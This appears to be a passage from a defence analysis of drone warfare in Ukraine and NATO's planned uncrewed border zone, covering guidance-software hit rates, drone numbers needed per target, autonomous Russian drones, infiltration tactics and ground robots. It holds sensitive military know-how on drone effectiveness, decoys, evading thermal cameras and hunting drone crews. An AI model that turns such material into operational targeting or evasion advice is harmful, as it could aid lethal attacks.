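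In August 2025, however, a weapons officer in a Ukrainian drone regiment told Watling that "my pilots would never use pixel lock if they can maintain the video feed". The officer explained that pixel lock made them far less effective against most targets. The exceptions were air-defence systems, other drones and the antennas of jammers, which have fairly regular outlines. Watling describes the officer's view as the prevailing one.

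The officer gave no hit rates, so this evidence is no more precise than CSIS's. But the officer had no product to sell and was describing what pilots choose to do. Watling also concentrated on units with unusually good results. Their pilots are probably better than average, and handing over control is more likely to worsen a good pilot's results.

Both accounts can be true. CSIS's interviewees were apparently comparing drones with and without the software across all missions, including those in which the drone loses its link, while the officer was talking only about flights on which the video still works.

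Suppose that a good pilot hits the target 80 percent of the time when the video lasts to the end of the flight, but that it lasts that long on only one flight in five. Without software, the overall success rate is 16 percent, about what CSIS's interviewees described. Now add terminal guidance software that hits 40 percent of the time. If the pilot marks the target early and the software takes over only when the video fails, the overall rate triples to 48 percent, with 16 points coming from flights where the video lasts and 32 from the rest. Manual control is still better whenever the video works, because the pilot hits twice as often as the software.

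This example explains the direction of the two findings better than their size. To bring the overall rate to 75 percent, the software would have to hit about 74 percent of the time by itself. That is hardly worse than the pilot, so the officer would have had little reason to complain. The different standards of success may explain some of the gap. A drone that hits a tank's thick front armour has landed within a reasonable radius, but a commander who needs the tank out of action would count it as a failure.

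Until somebody publishes counts of launches and hits, a planner should probably assume a hit rate closer to half than to three quarters, which also fits the record of Helsing's HF-1 around Pokrovsk. The software would help weak pilots most. A pilot who hits only 30 percent of the time with a perfect picture should use the software in the example on every flight, and a Baltic reservist with a day's training may well be that weak.

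### How many drones one target takes

If each drone has the same chance $p$ of hitting, and one drone's result does not affect another's, the chance of at least one hit from $n$ drones is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each drone has a 15 percent chance of hitting its target, a unit needs about ten drones for an 80 percent chance of at least one hit. It needs six if each drone's chance is 25 percent, which German planners seem to expect in combat, and two if it is 75 percent. If a simple FPV drone costs $500, ten cost $5,000, whereas two, each with a $100 guidance module, cost $1,200.

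CSIS reports that units with the software often need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. This is consistent with the reported hit rates. By the formula, eight or nine drones at 15 percent have a 73 to 77 percent chance of at least one hit, about the same as a single drone at 75 percent. The drone counts and hit rates may come from the same estimate, however, so they should not count as two pieces of evidence.

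The formula assumes the drones fail independently, but in war they often don't. Ten drones of one model carry the same software and fly through the same fog and jamming. Suppose drones hit 75 percent of the time on average, but on one day in five a shared problem stops them all. Their hit rate on the other days is then almost 94 percent. The last column of the table shows the effect of these shared failures.

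| Drones sent | 15% hit rate | 25% hit rate | 75% hit rate | 75% on average, but all fail together one day in five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 25% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 28% | 44% | 94% | 80% |
| 5 | 56% | 76% | 99.9% | 80% |
| 10 | 80% | 94% | over 99.9% | 80% |

With a shared weakness, the chance of a hit never rises above 80 percent, even if the unit sends a hundred drones. In the table, bad days also occur at random, but an enemy can choose to attack on them. Watling found that Ukrainian assault units prefer to attack in bad weather, or at the times of day when people and vehicles are about as warm as their surroundings and hard to see with thermal cameras. Russian units wait for bad weather too. So the day of a Russian attack would probably be worse for NATO's drones than an average day on a test range.

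A unit handles this problem better with weapons that fail for different reasons, such as cable-guided drones alongside self-guiding ones, than with more drones of the same kind. Watling notes that howitzers and mortars keep working in bad weather and heavy jamming.

A single hit may also achieve little. Suitably modified Ukrainian armoured vehicles can survive 10 to 15 FPV hits with repairable damage, according to Watling. Landing ten hits takes about 67 drones on average at a 15 percent hit rate, and about 13 at 75 percent. Better guidance therefore saves more drones against heavy armour than the usual comparison of ten drones with two suggests, but the attack remains expensive.

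### What the software achieved in 2026

The clearest change since the two studies is in mid-range strike drones. Ukraine defines these as one-way attack drones with a range of 30 to 200 kilometres, a definition that Germany's Virtus also fits. Watling found that most FPV drone kills happen within three kilometres of the front line, whereas mid-range drones can reach the roads that supply it.

Ukraine has used intermediate-range strike drones on a large scale since late 2025, according to RSIS's *Intermediate-Range Strike Drones* (2026), a commentary from a Singapore research school. One of them, the American-developed Hornet, uses AI to home in on its target. Such drones cost thousands of dollars each. In May 2026, analysts counted 130 mid-range strikes on Russian supply vehicles in southern and eastern Ukraine, after months of increases. Some drones dropped mines on a highway.

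The 130 strikes average about four a day. They show that the drones can hit vehicles far behind the front, but the hit rate is unknown because nobody has published how many drones Ukraine launched. It could have been 200 or 2,000. RSIS also links the campaign to Russia's net loss of territory that month, its first in years. The drones probably contributed, but the Russian advance had been slowing for several months and Russia had other problems, including a shortage of men.

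RSIS exaggerates when it describes drones with this kind of guidance as immune to jamming. An operator who has to pick out the truck needs video until that moment, and a link to a drone 100 kilometres away is vulnerable to jamming. A drone can do without the link only if it chooses the truck itself.

The campaign is more consistent with Watling's 2025 findings than it first appears. Ukrainian units then thought "powered bombs", drones that fly to a target without a pilot steering them, were easy to shoot down and often too weak to destroy what they hit. But trucks are soft targets, and Russia cannot put air defences along every road. Even drones that are shot down can be useful in large numbers, because Russian crews reveal their positions and use up missiles when they fire at them.

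Other Ukrainian evidence from 2026 shows more about how widely the software has spread than about how well it works. More than 200 Ukrainian companies develop or make drones with AI, and the state's online marketplace for military units offers 46 such products, according to ForUA's *ШІ почав контролювати безпілотники на полі бою* (2026). Дзеркало тижня's *Понад 70 систем із ШІ* reports that the armed forces use over 70 AI systems and that the defence ministry wants machine vision and AI on every drone at the front.

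Ukraine also claims that strikes using AI increased tenfold in 2026, according to Internetua. The starting point was probably low, since in 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI functions, about 0.5 percent of the nearly two million drones it contracted that year. The rise could also come entirely from using more of these drones, without any improvement in accuracy.

Ukrainian users seem enthusiastic. One person quoted in Radio Svoboda's *Знайшов – уразив* (2026), an October report on how the army uses AI, said the software can pick out a target from a kilometre away before the person notices it. That matches the range CSIS found in 2025. Radio Svoboda's headline describes drones that find and hit a target "without an operator", but УНН's *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* reported in September that AI could not yet replace the operator completely.

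### Decoys, camouflage and retraining

Recognition software learns from labelled pictures which patterns indicate a tank and which indicate a truck. Decoys copy those patterns, and camouflage hides them. Both armies in Ukraine use inflatable tanks and imitation guns. Watling reports that Russian infiltrators carry thermal sheeting on handles, holding it away from their bodies so that heat-sensing cameras are less likely to detect them.

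CSIS lists decoys among the most pressing problems for recognition software, yet also reports that AI can expose decoys and camouflage that fool the human eye. Both are probably true. Software trained on pictures of a particular inflatable tank may detect a detail that a tired pilot misses, but a new decoy can work until developers have collected pictures of it and retrained the software. Until then, if half the tanks in view are decoys that the software cannot distinguish from real ones, a unit needs twice as many drones for each real tank.

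People in Ukraine were still discussing dummy targets in autumn 2026. In October the news site LB.ua interviewed Maksym Savanevskyi, communications director of The Fourth Law, about whether anyone can fool AI guidance and how civilians should respond to drones that use it (LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо*, 2026).

Unfamiliar scenes can cause recognition errors even without deception. A tank in a Ukrainian field in July has a different outline and background from one under snow in an Estonian forest, or one with a cage welded over its turret. Snow also caused errors in Maven. Ukrainian developers adapt to such changes by training small models on small sets of images. They can update these models quickly and run them on cheap chips. The defence ministry lets companies train models on military data in a protected environment.

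NATO's members have far less of this material. CSIS advises countries without battlefield data to start collecting images well before they need them. They can photograph captured Russian vehicles in a Baltic winter, but those images would not show modifications that Russian crews make later. The first days of a war would therefore be a hard test for the software, and defenders facing a fast attack may not have time to retrain it.

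Countermeasures can quickly reduce a technical advantage. Skydio sent Ukraine a drone that used fixed radio frequencies and was built to US Army requirements from the early 2010s. Russian jamming cut its links and ruined its reputation. Skydio's staff made more than 30 visits to Ukraine between 2022 and 2024 while developing a successor that resists jamming and can navigate without satellites.

Self-guiding drones are now going through the same process. In late June 2026, Ukrainian forces used interceptor drones to shoot down Russian Molniya drones with AI functions for the first time, according to sUAS News' *Ukraine’s Defense Forces Down Russian AI-Equipped “Molniya” Drones for the First Time* (2026). An interceptor works whether or not its target has a radio link. Defenders can also learn from wreckage. Ukrainian specialists found an unencrypted computer in one Molniya and could see which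 kinds of objects its software searched for. Ukrainian companies encrypt their own software to make such analysis harder.

### How far Russia has come

In March 2025, a CSIS study by Kateryna Bondar found no full autonomy on the battlefield. A year later, she concluded in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) that Russia had probably fielded a fully autonomous weapon, the V2U attack drone. Ukrainian technicians who examined V2Us found a computer powerful enough to recognise targets, but none of the communication equipment an operator would need to control the drones. The drones had also flown through jamming and apparently chosen targets by themselves.

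Civilian engineers and volunteers developed the Molniya as a cheap attack drone, and the Russian state paid for mass production once it had worked in combat. *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia* (Zakharchenko, 2026) reports that by July 2026 Russia was using AI-equipped Molniyas in large numbers around the city of Zaporizhzhia, and cautions that ordinary drone detectors might give no early warning of them.

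On 6 July one of these drones exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises a New York Times investigation of the attack. The drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. Molniyas that investigators recovered in the city had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and each contained a small Nvidia computer. An operator had apparently set the petrol station as the destination and left the drone to choose its final target there. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), the drone's software had been trained to recognise propane tanks, but the drone failed to steer round a building and exploded before it reached them.

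Most of this account comes from Ukrainian officials and experts, who have an interest in publicising Russian misconduct, but the physical evidence is fairly strong. Reporters photographed the computers in two recovered drones, and Nvidia confirmed what they were. The lack of an antenna is good evidence that nobody was steering, but it doesn't show whether the drone chose a target or flew to a stored position. The claim that it chose a target therefore depends on the code that Ukrainian experts examined.

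If their reading is right, the Molniya meets the US definition of an autonomous weapon, because it selected and attacked a target without further human action. Its autonomy was still limited, since a person had chosen the petrol station and a propane tank is stationary and in the open. Finding a camouflaged vehicle in a forest would be much harder.

Russia has done this without advanced AI of its own by adapting open models from Western and Chinese developers and relying heavily on commercial electronics. Bondar examined 705 AI-related components from Russian uncrewed systems and found that more than half came from companies headquartered in the United States and less than 9 percent from companies headquartered in China. The Nvidia computer costs a few hundred dollars. Nvidia denies selling it in Russia but says it cannot track every device resellers pass on. Export controls may raise the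 price of such parts but are unlikely to keep them out of Russian drones.

Ukraine's former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov has said that the country is testing drones that select their own targets in occupied Crimea. But according to Meduza, by August 2026 both armies had used machine vision on a large scale only for the last stage of an attack, after an operator had chosen the target.

### Swarms

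A large group of drones is a swarm only if its members exchange information, divide up the work and adjust when one of them is lost or the target moves. In March 2025 CSIS found only small experiments with such swarms in Ukraine.

Small groups have since come closer. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that Ukrainian units had used Swarmer's software in combat more than 100 times, typically with three drones. People chose the targets, and the drones coordinated the timing of their strikes. On the Russian side, V2Us appear to coordinate by recognising visual markings on one another, which Bondar calls "swarm-like". The six drones over Zaporizhzhia are weaker evidence, because drones with the same route and software will fly together without coordinating.

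Coordination would greatly reduce the number of drones wasted on the same target. If ten drones each pick one of ten trucks at random, they will on average attack only six or seven different trucks. A swarm could send one drone to each. But the drones would need to communicate, and radio links between them are as open to jamming as the link to a pilot. Visual markings avoid jamming but work only while the drones can see each other, which is difficult at night or in cloud. Nobody has yet publicly documented a swarm of dozens of drones dividing up targets in combat, which is roughly what a defence against a whole armoured brigade would require.

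## Whether machines can stop an attack and hold ground

Ukraine has built something close to EFDI's uncrewed zone, even without large swarms. It greatly expanded its drone forces in 2024, and by August 2025 they could systematically find and attack Russian troops in a strip about 30 kilometres deep, which Watling calls an attrition belt. Sawser drew belts of the same depth for NATO. The Ukrainian belt is therefore the best available test of whether such a zone can wear down an invading army.

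### The attrition belt

Sweijs, Feldhusen and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons That Transfer*, a study for the Dutch army, describe a kill zone 10 to 30 kilometres deep. Movement there is practically impossible by day and dangerous at night, so troops mostly move in bad weather. *Drone Warfare And Officer Training*, an article in The Defence Horizon Journal, describes the bands in the Ukrainian concept behind the zone. Nothing is supposed to survive within 5 kilometres of the Ukrainian infantry, no vehicle within 10 to 15, and no artillery, headquarters or supply depot within 50. These limits are better read as goals, because Russian soldiers on foot do get through the first band.

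The clearest sign that the belt works is the fall in the number of Russian tanks near the front. Watling reports that Ukrainian reconnaissance detected 23 within 70 kilometres of the front line between 1 and 24 August 2025. In May 2023 it had detected 470 on the southern part of the front alone. The 95 percent drop understates the change, because the later count covers the whole front.

Drones account for only part of the change. The earlier count comes from an unusually busy place and time, because in May 2023 Russia was waiting for a Ukrainian offensive in the south. Russia also lost many tanks in those years, and its commanders could keep the rest out of range while infantry attacked. Watling notes that Russia has since used more armour again, in deliberate attacks rather than routinely. The tanks that commanders held back would be available for a war against NATO.

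Still, a defence that leads an enemy to leave its tanks behind has achieved much of what EFDI is meant to achieve. Sweijs and colleagues expect the constant surveillance to carry over to a NATO war, because the sensors are cheap and do not depend on control of the air. They think this surveillance favours the defender, unless the attacker can blind the sensors in at least one place for long enough to break through.

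Unlike EFDI, Ukraine's belt has infantry in it, who hold positions of two or three soldiers with minefields in front of them and artillery behind. The war has therefore tested drones working alongside infantry, and provides much less evidence about how machines would perform against an attacker on their own.

### How much of the damage drones do

Ukrainian officials attribute most battlefield hits to drones. In June 2026, then defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said that drone units had hit more than 800,000 verified targets since January and that drones accounted for over 90 percent of all hits, according to the Ukrainian news site Головне в Україні. In September, after leaving office, he put the figure at 95 percent of battlefield strikes (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*).

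Other estimates are lower. Molloy attributes 80 percent of casualties and 60 to 70 percent of damaged or destroyed equipment to drones. Valerii Zaluzhnyi, Ukraine's former commander-in-chief, credits them with two thirds of Russian front-line losses, according to Odessa Journal's *NATO has missed the drone revolution*. He regards drones as a revolution in warfare, so he had no obvious motive to choose a low number.

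Much of the disagreement comes from counting different things. Fedorov counted hits, while Molloy and Zaluzhnyi counted losses. The two are easily confused. For example, РБК-Україна's *Українські дрони від початку року уразили 800 тисяч ворожих цілей* (2026) reported Fedorov's 90 percent as a share of Russian losses.

Fedorov also said that about 167,000 Russian soldiers had died or suffered serious wounds in the same period, which is roughly one for every five drone hits. If 800,000 hits were 90 percent of the total, all other weapons made about 89,000 hits. If one drone hit in six killed or seriously wounded a soldier, drones would have caused about 133,000 of the 167,000 casualties, or 80 percent, and both Fedorov and Molloy would be right.

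The way Ukraine collects its data probably favours drones too. An attack drone films its own approach, and another drone often films the result, whereas a shell that lands in a wood at night may leave no record. Sweijs and colleagues explain that a bonus programme awards units points for verified strikes, which they exchange for better equipment. The programme has sped up innovation, but it also gives units a reason to document every drone strike.

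Even a hit does not always destroy the target. Ukrainian analysts told Watling that drones had destroyed only about half as many Russian artillery pieces as public claims suggest, because Russian crews recover and repair many damaged guns. The Australian Army Research Centre adds that the large volume of battlefield video makes it easy to mistake exceptional successes for typical ones.

Even an accurate figure for the share of Russian losses caused by drones would not show a European army what drones could do without other weapons. In RUSI's *NATO Should Not Replace Traditional Firepower with ‘Drones’*, the air power specialist Justin Bronk agrees that drones have become the main cause of these losses, but points out that minefields slow Russian troops and that artillery, missiles and glide bombs force them to spread out. A truck creeping around a minefield alone is a much easier target for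 a drone pilot than one speeding past with twenty others and their air defences.

### Why Ukraine still wants artillery and tanks

Watling lists several limits of FPV drones that better software would not remove. The drones do not work in bad weather, and their charges are too small for many targets. Soldiers can shield a position against them fairly easily, and the drones are comparatively easy to shoot down. A larger drone could carry enough explosive to wreck a bunker, but it would cost more and be easier to intercept. Ukrainian units prefer laser-guided artillery shells for hard targets like bunkers and consider eight to ten ordinary shells enough for soft ones.

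Artillery is also quicker than FPV drones. An FPV drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour takes six minutes to cover 10 kilometres, and a column driving at 30 kilometres an hour moves three kilometres in that time. A shell covers the same 10 kilometres in under a minute. According to Bronk, when Russian forces try to break through, many Ukrainian commanders still prize anti-tank missiles, ordinary artillery and BONUS shells, which release small charges that search for vehicles below. They value FPV drones more for causing steady losses, and the slower response matters less on a static front.

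The war in Ukraine has mostly shown that drones are good at wearing down an attacker over time. In the first two days of a Russian attack on Lithuania, the defenders would need to stop the advance quickly. This difference is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use Ukraine's experience to plan against a fait accompli.

The best Ukrainian assault units use drones to prepare an attack rather than to replace it. Watling describes a method that usually takes five to ten days. The unit first surveys the sector, cuts its supply routes with mines and drones, and destroys the positions it has found. It then uses FPV drones to keep the defenders from moving, suppresses them with artillery, jamming and robot-mounted machine guns, and sends in infantry with tanks and armoured carriers. Finally, fresh troops dig new positions. Ukrainian officers put losses at 5 to 10 percent in successful attacks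 using this method, against as much as 50 percent in unsuccessful assaults without it. These figures come from only two commanders, who developed the method themselves, so the real difference is probably smaller.

Small numbers of tanks survive in this system. One platoon that Watling observed had used the same four captured Russian tanks for over a year. The crews expected two to twelve hits per operation and regularly replaced the outer armour. A tank brings a large gun close to the enemy and draws fire that would otherwise fall on infantry. EFDI would need tank units like this one for the counterattack that is supposed to follow the uncrewed zone.

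### Infiltrators and the hunt for drone crews

Russia responded to the belt by sending soldiers through it in groups of two to five. They hang a radio round the neck and a torch between the legs to light their feet. A command post follows them by drone and guides each group to a hiding place. Once enough of them have gathered near a Ukrainian position, they can disrupt its supplies. They also force Ukraine to search the ground in front of its own lines, which exposes the drone crews doing the searching. In bad weather, larger groups then rush forward on motorbikes and buggies.

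A drone belt is less effective against infiltrators than against vehicles, because a man under thermal sheeting in a wood is hard to find and barely worth an expensive weapon. Watling attributes much of the problem to Ukraine's shortage of recruits, which leaves gaps in its lines. He found Russian infiltration increasingly effective in 2025, though it wasted lives. By late 2026 it was gaining very little ground. But NATO would start with few soldiers on the border, leaving gaps for infiltrators to use.

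Drone crews are more tempting targets than the drones. Losing a $500 drone costs Ukraine almost nothing, but a good pilot takes months to replace. FPV pilots must stay still while they fly, and Russian units can locate them by their radio signals and strike them with artillery, glide bombs or other drones. Controlling the drones by cable instead of radio does not make the crews safe. Reconnaissance drone teams cannot move away quickly either, because each has up to 1.5 tonnes of equipment.

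Russia specialises in hunting drone operators, and set up the Rubicon Centre, an elite drone organisation, in the summer of 2024. Kaushal and Cranny-Evans (2026), in *The Evolution of Russia’s Precision Strike*, found that the centre's units target Ukrainian drone operators and electronic warfare equipment. Bronk reports that casualties among Ukrainian operators rose rapidly in the spring and summer of 2025.

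Russia gains even when the drone crews survive, because the crews have to work from farther back. Suppose a drone can fly 15 kilometres. A crew 3 kilometres behind the front can hit targets up to 12 kilometres beyond it, but if the crew retreats to 10 kilometres, it can reach only 5 kilometres beyond the front. Enough pressure on the crews could reduce a 15-kilometre kill zone to a strip that a vehicle can cross in ten minutes.

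EFDI's uncrewed zone would share this weakness, because the pilots of its short-range drones would have to be in or just behind it. The Netherlands plans to recruit 1,000 to 1,200 people for drone and counter-drone units, while Russia's Unmanned Systems Forces have 101,000, according to Sweijs and colleagues. This compares one small ally's recruitment target with a whole Russian service, but it gives an idea of how many Russian personnel might be hunting NATO's drone crews.

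Kaushal and Cranny-Evans also found that drones complement massed artillery in the Russian army rather than replace it. Russia is still struggling to turn the combination into breakthroughs, so a drone-heavy army has trouble attacking through a drone-heavy defence. This is encouraging for NATO as the defender, but less so for a counterattack, in which its troops would have to cross a Russian defensive belt.

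### Watling's warning and the planners' reply

Watling doubts that NATO should copy what most Ukrainian units do. NATO is preparing its first wave of troops, at full strength, for a battle to recover territory in 2028, whereas Ukraine has been making the best use of its third or fourth wave in a long defence meant to wear Russia down. Ukraine turned to drones partly because they worked and partly because it could make them itself when shells, vehicles and recruits ran short.

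Watling argues that relying on fewer kinds of weapons also made Ukraine easier for Russia to counter, and Russia copied the Ukrainian drone tactics. Senior officers in Ukrainian drone regiments told him that they used FPV drones very inefficiently because they had nothing else, and that they could do much better with a wider range of weapons.

Bronk considers Russia's defences against drones the most formidable in the world, with jammers, nets and short-range air defence at every level of its ground forces. If NATO relied on massed drones, it would be using the kind of attack Russia has had the most practice defending against. He would rather NATO invested in air power. Once aircraft can reach the battlefield, bombs that cost about $20,000 to $30,000 each can destroy armoured vehicles and bunkers, and a single jet can drop several on one flight.

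Another of Bronk's arguments is weaker now than when he made it. In 2025 he pointed out that Ukraine was slowly losing ground despite being a world leader in drones, but Russia's advance has since nearly stopped. War on the Rocks, an American defence journal, similarly objects that drones have produced stalemate rather than decisive manoeuvre. But a defender who wants deterrence by denial should welcome a stalemate, provided that it sets in at the border. If it began only after Russia had taken Narva, Russia would have the fait accompli that NATO fears.

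EFDI's planners have a good reply to much of this, although Rosenberg did not mention Watling or Bronk by name. He told Manea that large numbers of cheap weapons will probably have an advantage over a few highly capable ones, but he wants a mix of both. He said NATO still needs Patriot interceptors and ATACMS, a long-range American missile.

The two sides' stated positions are close. Bronk recommends using cheap one-way attack drones to exhaust Russian air defences so that aircraft and artillery can get through, and the first part of EFDI would use them in much the same way. Watling thinks the combined method of the best Ukrainian units is a valuable starting point for modernising European armies.

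The underlying disagreement is about money and time. If a government buys drones in addition to shells, missiles and armoured vehicles, most of Watling's objection no longer applies. If it buys them as a cheaper substitute, it will be choosing the position that Ukraine was forced into. Rosenberg can describe the right mix, but each national parliament decides what to buy, and finance ministers will be tempted by the claim that a $500 drone can do the work of a tank. Watling's warning is therefore more useful as advice to governments than as a criticism of EFDI.

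### Hedgehog 2025

The Wall Street Journal reported that about ten Ukrainian drone operators, playing the enemy against a NATO force, "destroyed" nearly twenty armoured vehicles in a day during the Hedgehog 2025 exercise in Estonia in May 2025. The retired Canadian officers Charles Oliviero and Phil Halton cite this account in Modern War Institute's *The Menace of Misunderstanding*, where they examine the lessons others drew from the exercise. They note that nobody has published a report of its results.

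Sweijs and colleagues write that the Ukrainians eliminated two battalions in a single day of the exercise, but the article they cite, by Oliviero and Halton, gives only the number of vehicles. The larger claim may come from another account, though two battalions would normally have far more than twenty armoured vehicles between them.

The setting partly explains the result. Oliviero and Halton argue that such losses are inevitable if vehicles drive in dense columns with little concealment, infantry fail to spread out and nobody properly scouts the route. The exercise was in one respect easier for the NATO troops than a real war would be, because the Ukrainian operators were used to battlefields with twice as many drones.

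In another respect the exercise may have been much too hard. The public accounts do not explain what counted as a kill. If each kill took five hits and each drone had a 15 percent chance of hitting, the Ukrainians would have had to fly about 670 drones that day, or 67 per operator. They probably flew far fewer, so the exercise must have assumed much better accuracy, much weaker vehicles, or both.

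Hedgehog is therefore good evidence that NATO troops had not learned to move under drones, but it does not reliably show how many vehicles a drone team would destroy. *Drone Warfare And Officer Training* makes a similar distinction, calling the results of exercises "analytical rather than predictive". The article adds that repeated defeats by Ukrainian teams would suggest a real gap in NATO's doctrine, which seems right. But the result is a poor guide to how EFDI would perform, because it was NATO troops who moved carelessly in Estonia. EFDI would face Russian crews, who have spent years learning how vulnerable dense columns are to drones.

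### How many drones it would take to stop an attack

A rough estimate needs only three numbers. If $V$ is the number of vehicles to knock out, $k$ the average number of hits each one takes and $p$ the share of launched drones that hit, the number of drones is

$$N = \frac{V \times k}{p}$$

This estimate assumes an attack with 500 armoured vehicles, perhaps two brigades, and five hits to disable each one. Five is a guess, since one lucky hit can disable a tank, while the best-protected Ukrainian vehicles survive 10 to 15. The hit rates range from 15 percent for ordinary FPV drones to a disputed 75 percent for those with guidance software.

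| Hits needed per vehicle | 15% hit rate | 25% hit rate | 50% hit rate | 75% hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,300 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 700 |
| 5 | 16,700 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 3,300 |
| 10 | 33,300 | 20,000 | 10,000 | 6,700 |

The number of drones needed to stop an attack varies by a factor of 50, depending on the drones' hit rate and how many hits it takes to stop each vehicle. Neither number is well known. Halving the hits needed, by using a better warhead or aiming at a weaker spot, saves as many drones as doubling the hit rate.

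Concentrating the 16,700 FPV drones that EFDI would need in one sector would be harder than paying for them. At $500 each, they would cost about $8 million, roughly the price of a modern tank or less. Sweijs and colleagues cite an estimate that Ukraine uses 10,000 drones a day, so 16,700 would last it less than two days, but Ukraine spreads its drones along the whole front.

Crews are harder to find. If the attack has to be stopped in two days and each crew can fly ten drones a day, 16,700 drones require about 835 crews, all within range of the same part of the border. At a 75 percent hit rate, 167 crews would be enough. If Russian fire puts a third of the crews out of action at the start, the requirement rises to about 1,250 crews, or 250 at the higher hit rate. This is the best argument for guidance software in the uncrewed zone, because a border sector could plausibly have 250 trained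 crews at short notice but almost certainly not 1,250.

The estimate is too high in one way, because the defenders do not have to destroy every vehicle. An attacker who lost 150 of the 500 might stop, and knocking out 150 would take 5,000 drones at 15 percent or 1,000 at 75 percent. Rosenberg warns against counting on the attacker to stop. He thinks Western planners, who are very sensitive to casualties, too readily assume that Russia will give up after losing a certain proportion of its force.

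In other ways the estimate is too low. It leaves out decoys, drones wasted on vehicles that are already burning, and fog that grounds the whole force for a day. It also counts only vehicles, but the infantry inside them can climb out and continue on foot, and some will know how to infiltrate. Mines, ditches and artillery would reduce the number of drones needed, so a zone with 5,000 drones and good obstacles would probably be safer than one with 16,700 drones and no obstacles.

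### Robots that attack

Even if EFDI can stop vehicles, soldiers or machines have to hold the ground afterwards. Ukraine has gone further than any other country in using ground robots for this.

The attack near Lyptsi in December 2024 is the best-known case. Sergeant Volodymyr Dehtiarov, spokesperson of Ukraine's Khartiia Brigade, announced it on national television, according to Kyiv Independent's *For first time, Ukraine attacks Russian positions using solely ground, FPV drones*. Dispersed crews steered all the machines from what Dehtiarov called a second line, and the brigade had to plan its radio frequencies so that the machines did not interfere with one another. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine military deploys dozens of ground robots, UAVs, FPV drones* reports that one aim was to let the brigade's units advance further. The robots replaced infantry in the most dangerous part of the attack,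 but the brigade did not expect them to hold the ground.

In April 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky said that ground robots and drones alone had captured a Russian position for the first time in the war, that its defenders had surrendered, and that Ukraine had suffered no losses. He did not give the position's exact location or size. Ivan Stupak, a Ukrainian military analyst, thought it was probably small and of secondary importance, according to The Moscow Times' *Zelensky Says Kyiv Seized a Russian Position With Drones and Robots* (2026). Experts told the newspaper that the announcement was mainly a publicity move, though they also saw a real change behind it.

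Zelensky's phrase "exclusively by unmanned platforms" describes only what was on the battlefield, and people elsewhere could still have made the decisions. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) explains that people still remotely operate most ground robots, and that autonomous functions tend to handle narrow tasks such as highlighting enemy positions. Operators therefore almost certainly drove the machines in April too. It is unclear whether soldiers moved in afterwards. Accepting a surrender by remote control is impressive, but the prisoners had probably been under attack for some time. Assaulting men who refuse to come out would require a machine or a soldier to enter the trench.

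### Twenty-two thousand missions

In the same speech, Zelensky said that ground robots had carried out more than 22,000 missions in three months, and that each had saved a life. Monthly figures in the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *UGVs have performed over 100,000 frontline missions* (2026) add up to 24,543 missions for January to March. The ministry's later *Robots at work* (2026) describes these as counts of logistics and evacuation missions.

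So practically all of the 22,000 were trips to deliver supplies or bring back casualties, and few or none were attacks. Neither text separates supply trips from casualty trips, but Fedorov said that the vast majority of January's missions were logistics (Hubina, 2026, *Ukrainian ground robots carry out over 7,000 missions per month*). Supply trips were therefore probably most of the total, perhaps by a wide margin. Zelensky's claim about lives is too strong, since most soldiers who carry ammunition to the front come back, but sparing soldiers thousands of walks through a kill zone must have saved many lives.

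Combat robots are still rare. The Ukrainian manufacturer Tencore has delivered more than 4,000 ground robots, but it said in July that "a very small number" were in combat roles (Rozouvan, 2026, *Ukraine's Tencore says UGVs used in “small numbers” in combat roles*). The company expects that number to grow. Supply work is growing quickly. The ministry counted more than 25,000 missions in August, over three times as many as in January.

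Ground robots suit supply work because they are slow enough to be driven despite a delay in the video. At 12 to 15 kilometres an hour, a robot with a two-second delay rolls about eight metres further than its driver thinks. An FPV drone with the same delay would probably crash. Watling found that drivers could therefore sit in the brigade's rear, while a small team in a dugout near the front maintained the vehicles. This takes the driver out of danger but does not greatly reduce the number of people needed.

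The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, reports that one Ukrainian brigade moved more than 200 tonnes by robot in a month, as much as 10,000 soldiers carrying 20 kilograms each. But the work is slow and uncertain. One robot spent 88.5 hours on 18 trips, almost five hours each. A Ukrainian officer said that in some conditions robots fail to arrive four times out of five because of Russian drones and rough ground. A unit would then need five attempts for each delivery. Small Wars Journal puts the price of a robot at $10,000 to $30,000, so if all four failures were total losses, a single delivery would cost $40,000 to $120,000 in vehicles. An army might pay that to spare its soldiers, but it would need many robots.

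### Robots that hold a position

A robot with a machine gun reportedly held a Ukrainian position for about 45 days. The Lowy Institute mentions the case, and Small Wars Journal describes what appears to be the same operation. Ukraine's 3rd Army Corps called that operation its first fully robotic defence of a position. A remote operator probably aimed and fired the gun. Batteries and ammunition were the main limits, so the robot depended on resupply.

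This is the closest the war has come to EFDI's idea of replacing a garrison with machines. A soldier in that position would have faced six weeks of drones and shells. But the robot held the ground only in the narrow sense that it shot at anyone who tried to cross it. It could not search a cellar, repair its own camera or detect a group that slipped past in dead ground, terrain that a gunner cannot see. It is unclear from either account how hard Russia tried to take the position, and holding it for 45 quiet days would be much weaker evidence than holding it through five days of determined attacks.

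Watling, Sweijs and colleagues, and the Lowy Institute all conclude that infantry must still hold ground. RAND expects robots to support the fight rather than lead it in the near future. One reason is that soldiers can climb, jump and wade where wheeled and tracked machines get stuck. EFDI also relies on soldiers to hold ground, so the plan is weakest in the hours after attackers get past the drones and before those soldiers arrive.

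### Ground robots in a Latvian forest

Crystal Arrow, the Latvian exercise in May 2026, tested ground robots on the terrain that EFDI would have to defend. About 2,500 soldiers took part, according to Shephard Media's *NATO boosts uncrewed usage and shifts on concept of operations* (2026). The organisers gave ground robots to the battalion that played the enemy, while its opponents had only aerial drones. Brigadier General Gent said this was deliberate, so that friendly troops would learn what the threat was and how to counter it.

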